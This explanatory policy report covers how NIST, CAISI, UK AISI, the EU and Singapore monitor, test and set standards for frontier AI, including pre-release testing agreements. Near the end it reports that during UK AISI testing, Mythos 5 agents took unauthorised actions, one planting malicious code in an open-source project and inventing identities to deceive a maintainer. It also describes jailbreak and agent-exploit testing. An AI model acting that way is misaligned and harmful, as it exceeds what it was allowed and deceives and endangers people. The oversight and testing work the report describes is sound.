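AI 800-4, from March 2026, is about monitoring AI systems after release, a subject on which few accepted methods exist. CAISI therefore began by asking practitioners what they did and what they found difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, explain how they went about it:

1. They collected 23 papers that described real cases of monitoring or proposed ways to measure systems in use, and drafted a set of categories from them.
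2. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, the last and largest with NIST's consortium of outside organisations. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies.
3. They followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87 papers.
4. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks by type of monitoring and by the problem described, and the team put excerpts from the papers into the same categories.
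5. Reviewers from UK AISI, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology commented on drafts.

The resulting six categories of monitoring cover whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. For each category, the report lists gaps in knowledge and practical barriers, such as the difficulty of noticing when performance slowly declines.

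This method is good at identifying what troubles practitioners, but it cannot show which problems cause the most harm, since a topic may come up often just because many participants deal with it. Rao and colleagues describe the outside participants as coming from academia and industry, and people affected by AI systems might have named other problems. Still, participants did not only say what suited their employers. NIST's *New Report* on AI 800-4 lists the tension between competitive pressure and necessary oversight as one of the barriers.

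Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, which AI 800-4 does not provide. It came out about ten months after the workshops, and by then four of its eight authors had left NIST.

### Zero drafts: handing the text to someone else

NIST can also influence standards it does not control. In the United States, private bodies write most technical standards. Their members work through successive drafts until they reach broad agreement, which often takes years and favours organisations that can pay staff to attend. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to give these bodies initial drafts of AI standards, which it calls zero drafts, to develop further.

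NIST picks a topic and collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute. It publishes an outline, takes comments, and develops the outline into a preliminary standard, which it submits to a private standards body as a proposal. The early topics were how to document AI models and datasets and how to test AI systems.

A small company or a university researcher can influence a standard without joining the body that publishes it, though the body's members can rewrite or drop their contributions. Many standards bodies charge for the published document, so contributors might have to buy a standard they helped write. The standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it.

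### Britain's best-practice programme

The UK government's guidance began with *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published in October, days before the Bletchley summit. It described nine kinds of safety practice for developers, including model evaluations, security controls and ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The government also encouraged companies to publish their own safety policies before the summit.

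Three years later, UK AISI decided that practice had fallen behind. It published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, after the prime minister promised in a speech to the UN to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute argued that risks now appear earlier, while a developer is still building a model, so pre-deployment testing can come too late for them. Later that month, it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) during the institute's own testing.

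*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes a post by UK AISI as technical guidance on gaps in both training and evaluation. In the post, UK AISI sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. It proposes to develop them with companies, other governments and technical bodies such as CAISSI, and hopes the results "could later inform formal technical standards". It says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

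UK AISI could not force companies to follow its recommendations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on companies' goodwill. Working with developers should produce practices they can follow. But the institute also needs those companies to keep giving it access, so it has a reason to avoid recommending anything they strongly dislike. The programme is too new to show whether this will happen.

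American agencies addressed the same subject that month and finished their guidance sooner. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent acts against its operator's rules during training or evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agent is contained before work resumes, and notifying the government. CAISI wrote them with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a task group from NIST's consortium gave feedback. NIST had held a workshop on such incidents in May, so the guidance took about five months. It was probably finished quickly because the work was urgent, the subject was narrow, and the agencies could adapt an existing framework for handling cyber incidents.

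### The EU's code, which has a law behind it

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it explains how to meet legal duties under the AI Act. The Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe to document them and have a policy on copyright. Suppliers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance, and companies that refuse to sign must satisfy the regulator in some other way. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

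The drafting process was more elaborate than any NIST has used for the AI 800 series. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with serious risks from the most capable models, covering how to identify and assess them, what technical measures to take, and how companies should govern themselves. More than 1,000 people and organisations contributed, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July.

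About two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access to the drafting of the code. Developers met the chairs in separate workshops. Most other participants had only large online meetings, where they submitted written questions and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The two groups believed this had helped the industry weaken the code.

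The Commission defended the separate workshops by explaining that the code is addressed mainly to developers, who would have to follow it. It also promised to give all participants the minutes. That is a reasonable case for consulting developers closely, and the minutes would let others see what developers had asked for. But reading them afterwards would not let anyone challenge a claim while the chairs were considering it. Meta's refusal suggests that, even with this access, developers did not get everything they wanted.

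American developers have a similar but less visible advantage with NIST. They can send comments like everyone else, but they also work with the center on the evaluations it bases its guidance on.

### Making voluntary guidance matter through procurement

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but its government is a very large customer. On 18 March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop evaluation methods for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models before adopting them. The methods are meant to test performance and security in federal employees' actual work. CAISI and GSA also plan tools for checking how a system performs once an agency is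 using it.

CAISI's testing guidance is voluntary, but it can gain force through government purchasing. CAISI recommends a way to test models, GSA turns the recommendation into a checklist, and agencies use the checklist to choose products. A company that ignores the advice may then lose sales to a competitor that follows it. This process could reach many agencies. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi, GSA's evaluation platform, by June 2026, with another 16 due to join by the end of the year.

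A contract can turn advice into an obligation. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA was also proposing a standard clause for AI contracts, separate from its agreement with CAISI. The clause would give the government a right to evaluate a contractor's system and would set rules on reporting security incidents. A company that signed such a contract would have to accept the tests, even though no law required it to. But the clause was only a draft in March 2026, and procurement terms do not bind developers that do not seek government contracts.

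Procurement also lets the government decide what counts as a good result. The proposed tests would cover safety and truthfulness, but also "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. Contractors would have to allow the use of their technology for "any lawful Government purpose". FedScoop connects this condition with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that ended in a government-wide ban on the company. It was unclear whether the evaluations under CAISI's agreement would look for the political bias targeted by President Trump's order against "woke" AI. GSA said the partnership was meant to make adoption faster and more secure. Its spokesman did not answer FedScoop's questions about how the government would score the models or whether it would publish the results.

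## What does NIST's consortium of companies, universities and non-profits do?

NIST's consortium is a research group of nearly 190 outside organisations that contribute expertise, data and software to NIST's work on measuring AI. The public can see that the group contributed to AI 800-4, the report on monitoring, and to the October 2026 guidance on AI incidents, but can see little of its other work. NIST publishes few records of the group's activities, and members sign a contract that restricts what they can say.

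### From AISIC to the NIST AI Consortium

NIST invited organisations to join the consortium in November 2023, the same month the government announced the US AI Safety Institute. In its *Federal Register Notice*, NIST gave the consortium the job of building a "measurement science" for AI, meaning methods that give comparable results in different laboratories. The aim was to promote "safe and trustworthy AI", particularly in the most advanced systems.

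More than 600 organisations had sent letters of interest in joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) by the deadline in January 2024. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February with over 200 members. That was about a third of the applicants. The founding list (NIST, 2024) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as banks, a tractor maker, a seed company, the New York Public Library and the Free Software Foundation.

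Members met in person for the first time that December, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. BABL AI, a member that audits AI systems, said 280 organisations were represented. It said the first year's work covered synthetic content, managing the risks of generative AI, evaluation methods, red-teaming, and the safety and security of frontier models.

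In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, NIST gave members a revised agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST also removed the development of tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. The new agreement asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of "human flourishing" and economic competitiveness. The 2024 Republican platform, which The National quotes, had also promised AI development rooted in "human flourishing".

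The consortium then made almost no news for a year. By June 2025 NIST was no longer accepting letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated that month. NIST's one-page summary of its AI work, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), mentions "an AI R&D consortium with over 290 members" without naming it. The consortium did take part in one of the AI 800-4 workshops that spring.

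On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. In the new notice, NIST changed only the end of the sentence describing the group's purpose. Its measurement science was originally meant to promote safe and trustworthy AI, and would now "promote the development and use of AI" (NIST, 2026). The White House's AI Action Plan had recommended this change of direction in July 2025. By 20 October, after the president's order on terminology, NIST was asking applicants for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology", meaning the measurement of AI.

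The wording is a poor guide to what the group will study. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the notice, lists 13 focus areas. They include cybersecurity, health care, farming, monitoring AI systems after their release, and authenticating digital content, a subject that the 2025 agreement had cut back.

The consortium's membership has changed more than its purpose. In May 2026, NIST said the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations, but the list NIST updated on 20 October has 190 entries, and three universities appear in it twice. NIST does not explain this fall of about a third. Existing members had to sign another amended agreement in 2026, so the list may include only those that have signed. Some of the missing organisations may have objected to the new terms, and others may have merged, closed or lost interest.

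The changes in membership only weakly support a political explanation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research institute Data & Society, Stanford University and the open-model groups Hugging Face and EleutherAI were on the founding list but are missing from the current one. Accenture, Visa and Wells Fargo are missing too. Several organisations concerned with civil rights or privacy remain, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the World Privacy Forum has joined since the launch. Other names new to the list include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. The largest American developers are still members.

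### Joining

An organisation applies by sending NIST a letter of interest, which sets out the role it wants, the expertise it offers and the products or data it would bring. NIST screens applicants under internal procedures and admits those that pass in the order their complete letters arrived. It accepts letters all year and expects to review them about twice a year. Foreign organisations can join, and current members include Queen Mary University of London and the University of Genoa.

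Members contribute expertise in subjects ranging from security flaws to psychometrics, the science of designing tests for people. They can also supply AI models, datasets, computing infrastructure or workshop space. NIST negotiates access to unreleased models separately with each developer, because membership does not provide it.

Individuals cannot join the consortium. An independent researcher would have to take part through a company, university or other legal entity that names the researcher in its contract. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, requires the contract to name everyone who contributes, even someone who helps with the research for a few days and never deals with NIST or another member. A new colleague cannot contribute until NIST has signed an amendment to the contract.

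These rules let NIST know who is handling shared material, which matters when the material concerns chemical weapons or includes a company's confidential data. They also make it hard to bring in the right person at short notice, so a university group that needed a statistician for one week would probably do without one.

### What the contract lets each side do

The contract is a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, or CRADA. Congress created these agreements in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could do joint research with companies and others. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, premises and intellectual property, but it cannot pay its partners, so consortium members cover their own costs. A large developer can easily assign two engineers to a task group, but a small non-profit has to find a donor to pay for the engineers' time.

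Federal law also sets out who owns what. Suppose that work under a CRADA produces a new technique for detecting whether someone has tampered with a model's training data:

- If a member's employee invents the technique, the member can keep the patent. In return, it normally gives the government a free licence to use the invention for government purposes.
- If a NIST employee invents it, the partner can choose an exclusive licence in an agreed field, such as medical software. Where there are several partners, the laboratory has to offer them rights that together add up to the same thing. The government again keeps a free licence.
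- If a member brings confidential commercial data to the project, NIST cannot disclose it.
- If the research itself produces information that would count as confidential had it come from a company, NIST can withhold it from the public for up to five years.

Patents will probably matter less to the consortium than to drug research, because most of its planned products are documents, templates and testing methods. American copyright does not cover what NIST employees write as part of their jobs, so anyone in the United States can copy a template they wrote. Members normally keep ownership of their own text and software unless they agree otherwise in their contract.

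The law leaves many details to the individual contract. In 2024 NIST published the consortium's agreement on its website. In its 2026 instructions to applicants, NIST offers the template to those who qualify, so an organisation may have to apply before it can read the terms.

### The six task groups

NIST announced six task groups in May 2026, with some indication of what each should produce:

- AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft is to write a preliminary standard for private standards bodies to develop. It covers whether a system meets its design requirements and whether it is good enough for its intended use. A hospital's dictation software could meet a requirement to get 95% of words right and still be unfit for use because it confuses the names of drugs.
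- Annotation for AI Risks & Validity is to help build a toolkit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and effects of AI. Annotation means labelling material such as transcripts, for example by marking each answer that contains dangerous advice. The labels are useful only if different people would apply them in roughly the same way.
- AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods is to collect gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation from many kinds of organisation, and rank them by priority.
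- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) is to work with IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It is to look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that analysts can rely on language models.
- AI Documentation Cards is to produce standard templates for describing datasets, models, complete systems and tests. A card for a model might list its intended uses, its training data and its known faults.
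- Chemical and Biological Security is to share what members learn about measuring AI in those fields. NIST is restarting this group from the earlier consortium and has not named a document or tool that it should produce.

Outsiders could later check whether a preliminary standard, a toolkit, a ranked list of problems and a set of templates have appeared. It will be harder to tell whether the consortium was responsible, because some of these products might have appeared without it. NIST had already chosen testing and documentation as the first subjects of its zero drafts project, and it had launched ARIA two years before it announced these groups.

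Red-teaming and synthetic content, two of the subjects that BABL AI listed in 2024, no longer have their own groups. The general group on evaluation methods could cover red-teaming. Work on authenticating content has no obvious place among the six groups, although it is a focus area in the notice.

National security research may take place in separate groups. According to PolicyRisk, NIST alone decides which members can join these groups, and it can impose extra security requirements on them.

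### Did the work resume, and what has come out of it?

At the end of July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. As of late October, it does not appear to have announced a restart or published a finished product from any of the six groups. The best evidence that members are working is that a consortium task group gave feedback on the October 2026 incident guidance, though this does not show that all six groups are active. Incidents do not appear in the published description of any of the six groups, so NIST has probably either widened the work of one group or created another.

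FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear what the group was doing. This is slightly overstated, because NIST did publish an account of the 2024 plenary, and AI 800-4, published two months before the article, explains how its authors used the workshop with the consortium.

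FedScoop's main point still holds, because a group that once had 280 members should have left more evidence than that after two and a half years of work. AI 800-4 also drew on other workshops and published papers, so its conclusions might have been similar without the consortium. Three federal agencies were behind the guidance on incidents. Consortium members advised on both documents, but NIST staff and their partners wrote them.

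Such advice can still be valuable. NIST can send a draft to specialists at nearly 190 organisations that have already signed a contract, which is much faster than recruiting reviewers one at a time. This may have helped the agencies finish the incident guidance quickly. But the published guidance doesn't show which suggestions came from members, or whether NIST rejected any.

NIST originally promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and repeated the promise on the page for the renamed group. However, according to its instructions to applicants, the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, goes to members. There are good reasons to keep some of that material private, especially on biological weapons and intelligence work, but they do not apply to a template for describing a dataset or a list of a task group's meeting dates.

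### One approved statement

Under the amended contract, a member may make only one statement about the consortium. In three sentences, the member says that it is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science for AI, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, and that two Federal Register notices give more information. Those notices describe the consortium's plans but not what it has achieved.

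NIST also tells members that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" if it learns of one. Members can share consortium news on social media if NIST published it first. Members who plan an opinion article or another piece for the public are to send the draft to NIST, whose staff will review it and clear it with the public affairs office.

NIST does not give its reasons there, but the approved statement suggests one. Companies pay attention to NIST's measurements because the agency has no product to sell, and a vendor could easily use "member of the NIST consortium" to imply that NIST had approved its software. With so many members, checking each advertisement separately would take a lot of staff time. NIST may also want to stop members from revealing one another's confidential information or presenting an early idea as government policy.

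These reasons justify a ban on claims of endorsement and on leaks, but the rule covers far more. Unless NIST cleared the text, a member could not say publicly that its task group had stalled, that NIST had ignored a serious objection to a draft, or that the group had found a testing method useless. Scientists usually find mistakes in a method by arguing about it in public, but here the people who know the work best need permission from the agency whose work they would be criticising.

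The guidance does not specify whether the duty to clear articles applies only to those about the consortium, or whether it includes scientific papers. Read literally, the guidance could cover anything a member publishes, which would be unworkable for a university or a newspaper's regular contributor. NIST probably means articles that discuss the consortium. But a cautious lawyer at a member organisation might advise staff to avoid criticising NIST's work on AI, and a small group that depends on its place in the consortium would have good reason to follow that advice.

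NIST was more open to members' public comments in 2024. For the launch, it published comments from members, including one from the president of the chipmaker AMD, who was "excited to be working with NIST". BABL AI later announced that one of its consultants had attended the plenary, and it described what members discussed there. Its account is one of the few public records of that meeting, and publishing it under the 2026 terms would need NIST's clearance.

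A narrower rule could address the endorsement problem. NIST could require the same disclaimer in every statement, forbid members to use its name in advertising, and protect confidential material, while letting members describe their own work and opinions. NIST would occasionally have to correct a misleading claim, but the public would learn much more about what the consortium does.

### Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

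Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organises outside contributors differently. In June 2023 it set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit company it owns, to develop AI Verify, the government's testing framework and software, as an open-source project. The foundation started with more than 60 general members and seven premier members. The premier members, which help to set the foundation's direction, were IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the Singaporean company Aicadium.

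NIST's consortium is a set of contracts with no legal existence of its own, whereas the foundation is a separate organisation owned by a government. The consortium also has no tier of members with a formal role in choosing its work. Large companies therefore have less official influence in it than in the foundation, though they can still afford to send more people than smaller members can.

The foundation has published much more that outsiders can examine. Anyone can download the code for AI Verify and Project Moonshot. The foundation and IMDA also published a catalogue of language-model evaluations in October 2023 and a governance framework for generative AI in May 2024. In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, then published what the participants had learned. Some participants were businesses with products in use,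 so other companies could see which tests were practical.

The difference is partly due to the two groups' purposes. The foundation exists largely to develop and promote software, so it naturally publishes its work, whereas NIST's consortium mostly advises an agency that publishes under its own name. AI vendors help direct the foundation that writes the tests, but an outsider who suspects that Google or Microsoft has influenced a Moonshot test can read its code, although publishing the code does not prove that the test is good.

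The American and Singaporean approaches are also partly compatible. NIST (2024) lists a "crosswalk" between AI Verify and NIST's own risk management framework among NIST's achievements of November 2023. The crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one to the parts of the other, so a company that has already followed AI Verify can see which of NIST's recommendations it has covered.

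## How do institutes get to test companies' unreleased models?

Institutes negotiate with developers for access to unreleased models. In Britain and the United States, the usual result is a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends to do. These agreements have sometimes given testers deep access, including to versions of a model with no safeguards. But a developer can still provide a model late, give testers only part of the access they want, or withhold the next model.

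### From promises to agreements

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test their systems before release. That October, the British government asked developers about their safety policies, and Anthropic's reply, *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, includes a section on model evaluations. At the Bletchley summit in November, leading developers agreed that governments should help to test new models before release. None of these promises specified how long testers would have or what a developer would do about a bad result.

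Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not let UK AISI test their new models before release. The institute could nonetheless have begun such tests by February, as it claimed, because it needed only one willing company.

The American institute got its first agreements that summer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give the institute early access to its next model. *OpenAI open to federal safety testing*, an article on the trade site Techstrong.ai, mentions a similar deal with the British institute in June. It also points out that OpenAI made the offer weeks after The New York Times revealed a security breach that the company had not made public, so OpenAI needed to repair its reputation.

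NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. The institute would get access to major new models from both companies before and after release. It would also research with them how to measure and reduce risks, and work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them.

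The first published results came from the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The Claude results came out on 19 November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the o1 results came out on 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released it. The developers had been able to use the findings before release.

### What the later agreements cover

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement mentions Meta.

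The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and some joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons or hostile states that they could not send to a company's ordinary servers.

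NIST said in the same announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That total may also include tests after release and other research, since the preceding sentence mentions both alongside tests before release. Several evaluations could also concern the same model, and the announcement doesn't list them.

UK AISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft on the same day as the American one. It covers the evaluation of high-risk capabilities, the testing of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand harm from AI. The institute describes its December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind as a research memorandum. The memorandum expanded an existing collaboration, so its emphasis on research does not show that DeepMind gives the institute less access to its models than Microsoft does. In February 2026 the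 institute also began a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, on the security and social effects of voice systems.

NIST's announcements summarize the American agreements but don't reproduce them. Readers can't tell from the announcements alone whether a developer has promised a minimum number of days for testing, or how much notice it must give before it withdraws. The British government has published broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are not legally binding and cover economic opportunities as well as security.

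### A test from start to finish

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains that staff design the experiments, get them reviewed and draft the report before the developer gives them access to the model. The institute calls this preregistration. It saves time once the model arrives and makes it harder to change the research question after seeing the results.

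The institute wants access to the version of a model that the public will use and to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers need the helpful-only version to measure the model's abilities, because a refusal can hide what it knows, and the public version to measure its protections. They also want to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk to the company's engineers about their own results. In return, the institute has to protect commercial secrets, so it gives each company and each test a code name and lets only staff on a named list see the material.

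OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American testers most of this in 2025. The two companies and UK AISI published accounts of the work that September, which make it the best-documented case of such access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the protections against biological misuse in two products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI received:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards;
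- helpful-only models;
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that watch for dangerous requests.

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that testers could keep working when it would normally have blocked them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to the company's classifiers, which are programs that detect and block attempts to get round a model's protections. Testers could see the scores the classifiers gave each attempt. They also received models with every level of protection, from none to the full set.

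The time available decides how much the testers can do. In 2024 UK AISI was trying out three levels of testing, with worrying results at one level leading to the next:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual work, including some attacks by experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests take several weeks. They involve full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies that compare people using the model with people using only existing tools, such as a search engine.

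Testing a model that needed all three could therefore take well over a month, longer than a company may want to wait. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model, though it did not yet know how to define "similar" or check that the results applied to the newer model. In November 2025 it published findings on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a snapshot leaves more time to fix problems, but changes the developer makes before release may put the results out of date.

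The 2025 work avoided some of this pressure because the companies did not tie it to a single launch. UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections from May until GPT-5 came out in August, and the two teams met about once a week. Anthropic reports daily contact with the institutes at critical times.

Once testers have access, they try to get the best performance they can from the model, which evaluators call elicitation. They improve the instructions, adjust settings, provide tools, train the model further or break its safeguards. Suppose a model solves 8 of 40 hacking puzzles with a plain instruction and one attempt, but 22 with better instructions and a set of tools. The higher figure is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. But methods adjusted on those 40 puzzles may work only on them, so the institute develops its methods on one set of tasks and measures the model's performance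 on another. The institute admitted in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim it had found a model's limits.

Tests of safeguards need a similar effort. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's protections across a range of harmful questions. CAISI looked for ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and log in to websites for its user. It found two and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, so a test a few days shorter might have recorded both as harmless. More work showed that an attack using both flaws could, in some circumstances, have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time.

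The testers then report to the developer. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses from UK AISI, as well as the two from CAISI. Anthropic gives no total, but it describes several kinds of weakness that testers found, some before release and others afterwards.

Repairs range from quick fixes to redesigns. OpenAI fixed the two flaws CAISI found within one business day. UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to change its product, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its classifiers, but OpenAI doesn't say how long those changes took. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, but after one discovery it redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that attack. UK AISI tested OpenAI's prototypes again after each round of changes. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the protections substantially stronger. Anyone developing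 a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how unsafe the products were. The testers had inside information and special permissions that a criminal would lack, so they could find problems that might otherwise have stayed hidden for years. A short list would not have proved that a product was safe either, because testers with less time or access also find fewer faults.

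The last step is a public summary. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies for details. NIST's statement does much the same. The fullest public accounts of what the government testers found therefore come from the companies they tested.

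### What each side gains, and what a developer can refuse

A developer gets help from people who understand weapons, intelligence and cyber-attacks, some of whom know things a company could not legally find out. It can also tell customers that a government has examined its protections. OpenAI also has a political interest. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it argues for a single national system in which the federal government leads testing of the most advanced models through a stronger CAISI. A record of successful cooperation helps that argument, and a single system would spare OpenAI from following different rules in each state.

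Testing a model before release lets governments learn what it can do before criminals or foreign states can use it. It also gives them experience to use in their guidance and a chance to have problems fixed while that is still easy. It does not prove that a model is safe, and UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system.

The companies made the 2025 repairs voluntarily. Under the 2024 memoranda, the American institute gives feedback, and NIST's announcement mentions no duty to act on it. A developer could release a model despite a finding it thought unimportant. This could happen in good faith, because the seriousness of most weaknesses is a matter of judgement. The testers may consider an attack a serious danger while the company considers it unrealistic because it requires unusual access.

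A developer can also leave a tester out altogether. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported that similar American organisations had received access and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American companies. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time.

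Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that American restrictions on the model are not enough to explain it, because UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though that model was also limited to selected American organisations.

In those earlier tests, UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

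Anthropic accepted that failures in the model's behaviour and in security controls had both contributed to the incident, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. It is not known whether this affected the decision on Mythos 5.1. The incident does show a risk of deep access, because a model without safeguards is the most useful version for measuring danger but also the most likely to do damage if the institute's containment fails. A developer could reasonably ask for better containment before handing over another such model.

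UK AISI might still receive Mythos 5.1 later and find faults in it. But as Ticong notes, the institute missed the chance to test the model while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump tried to make American testing more systematic with an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told several agencies to set up a secret process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

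The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

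Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Press reports often describe this period as the month before public release, which may come later. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone else in October, the government's access could begin on 2 August. A developer that allowed only one week would still comply with the order.

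*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order's final text with a draft that Trump rejected in May. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days would probably be enough for UK AISI's light and standard tests, but it would leave little time for an elevated test if the earlier tests produced alarming results, especially if the developer then had to fix problems.

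The order gives CAISI a smaller role than the May agreements had suggested. In those agreements, the Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. The order, which does not name CAISI, has the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

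In its first weeks, the system worked through pressure and private negotiation. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week period in which OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group. The government had not published criteria for choosing which organisations got access. De Mooy thinks the companies probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

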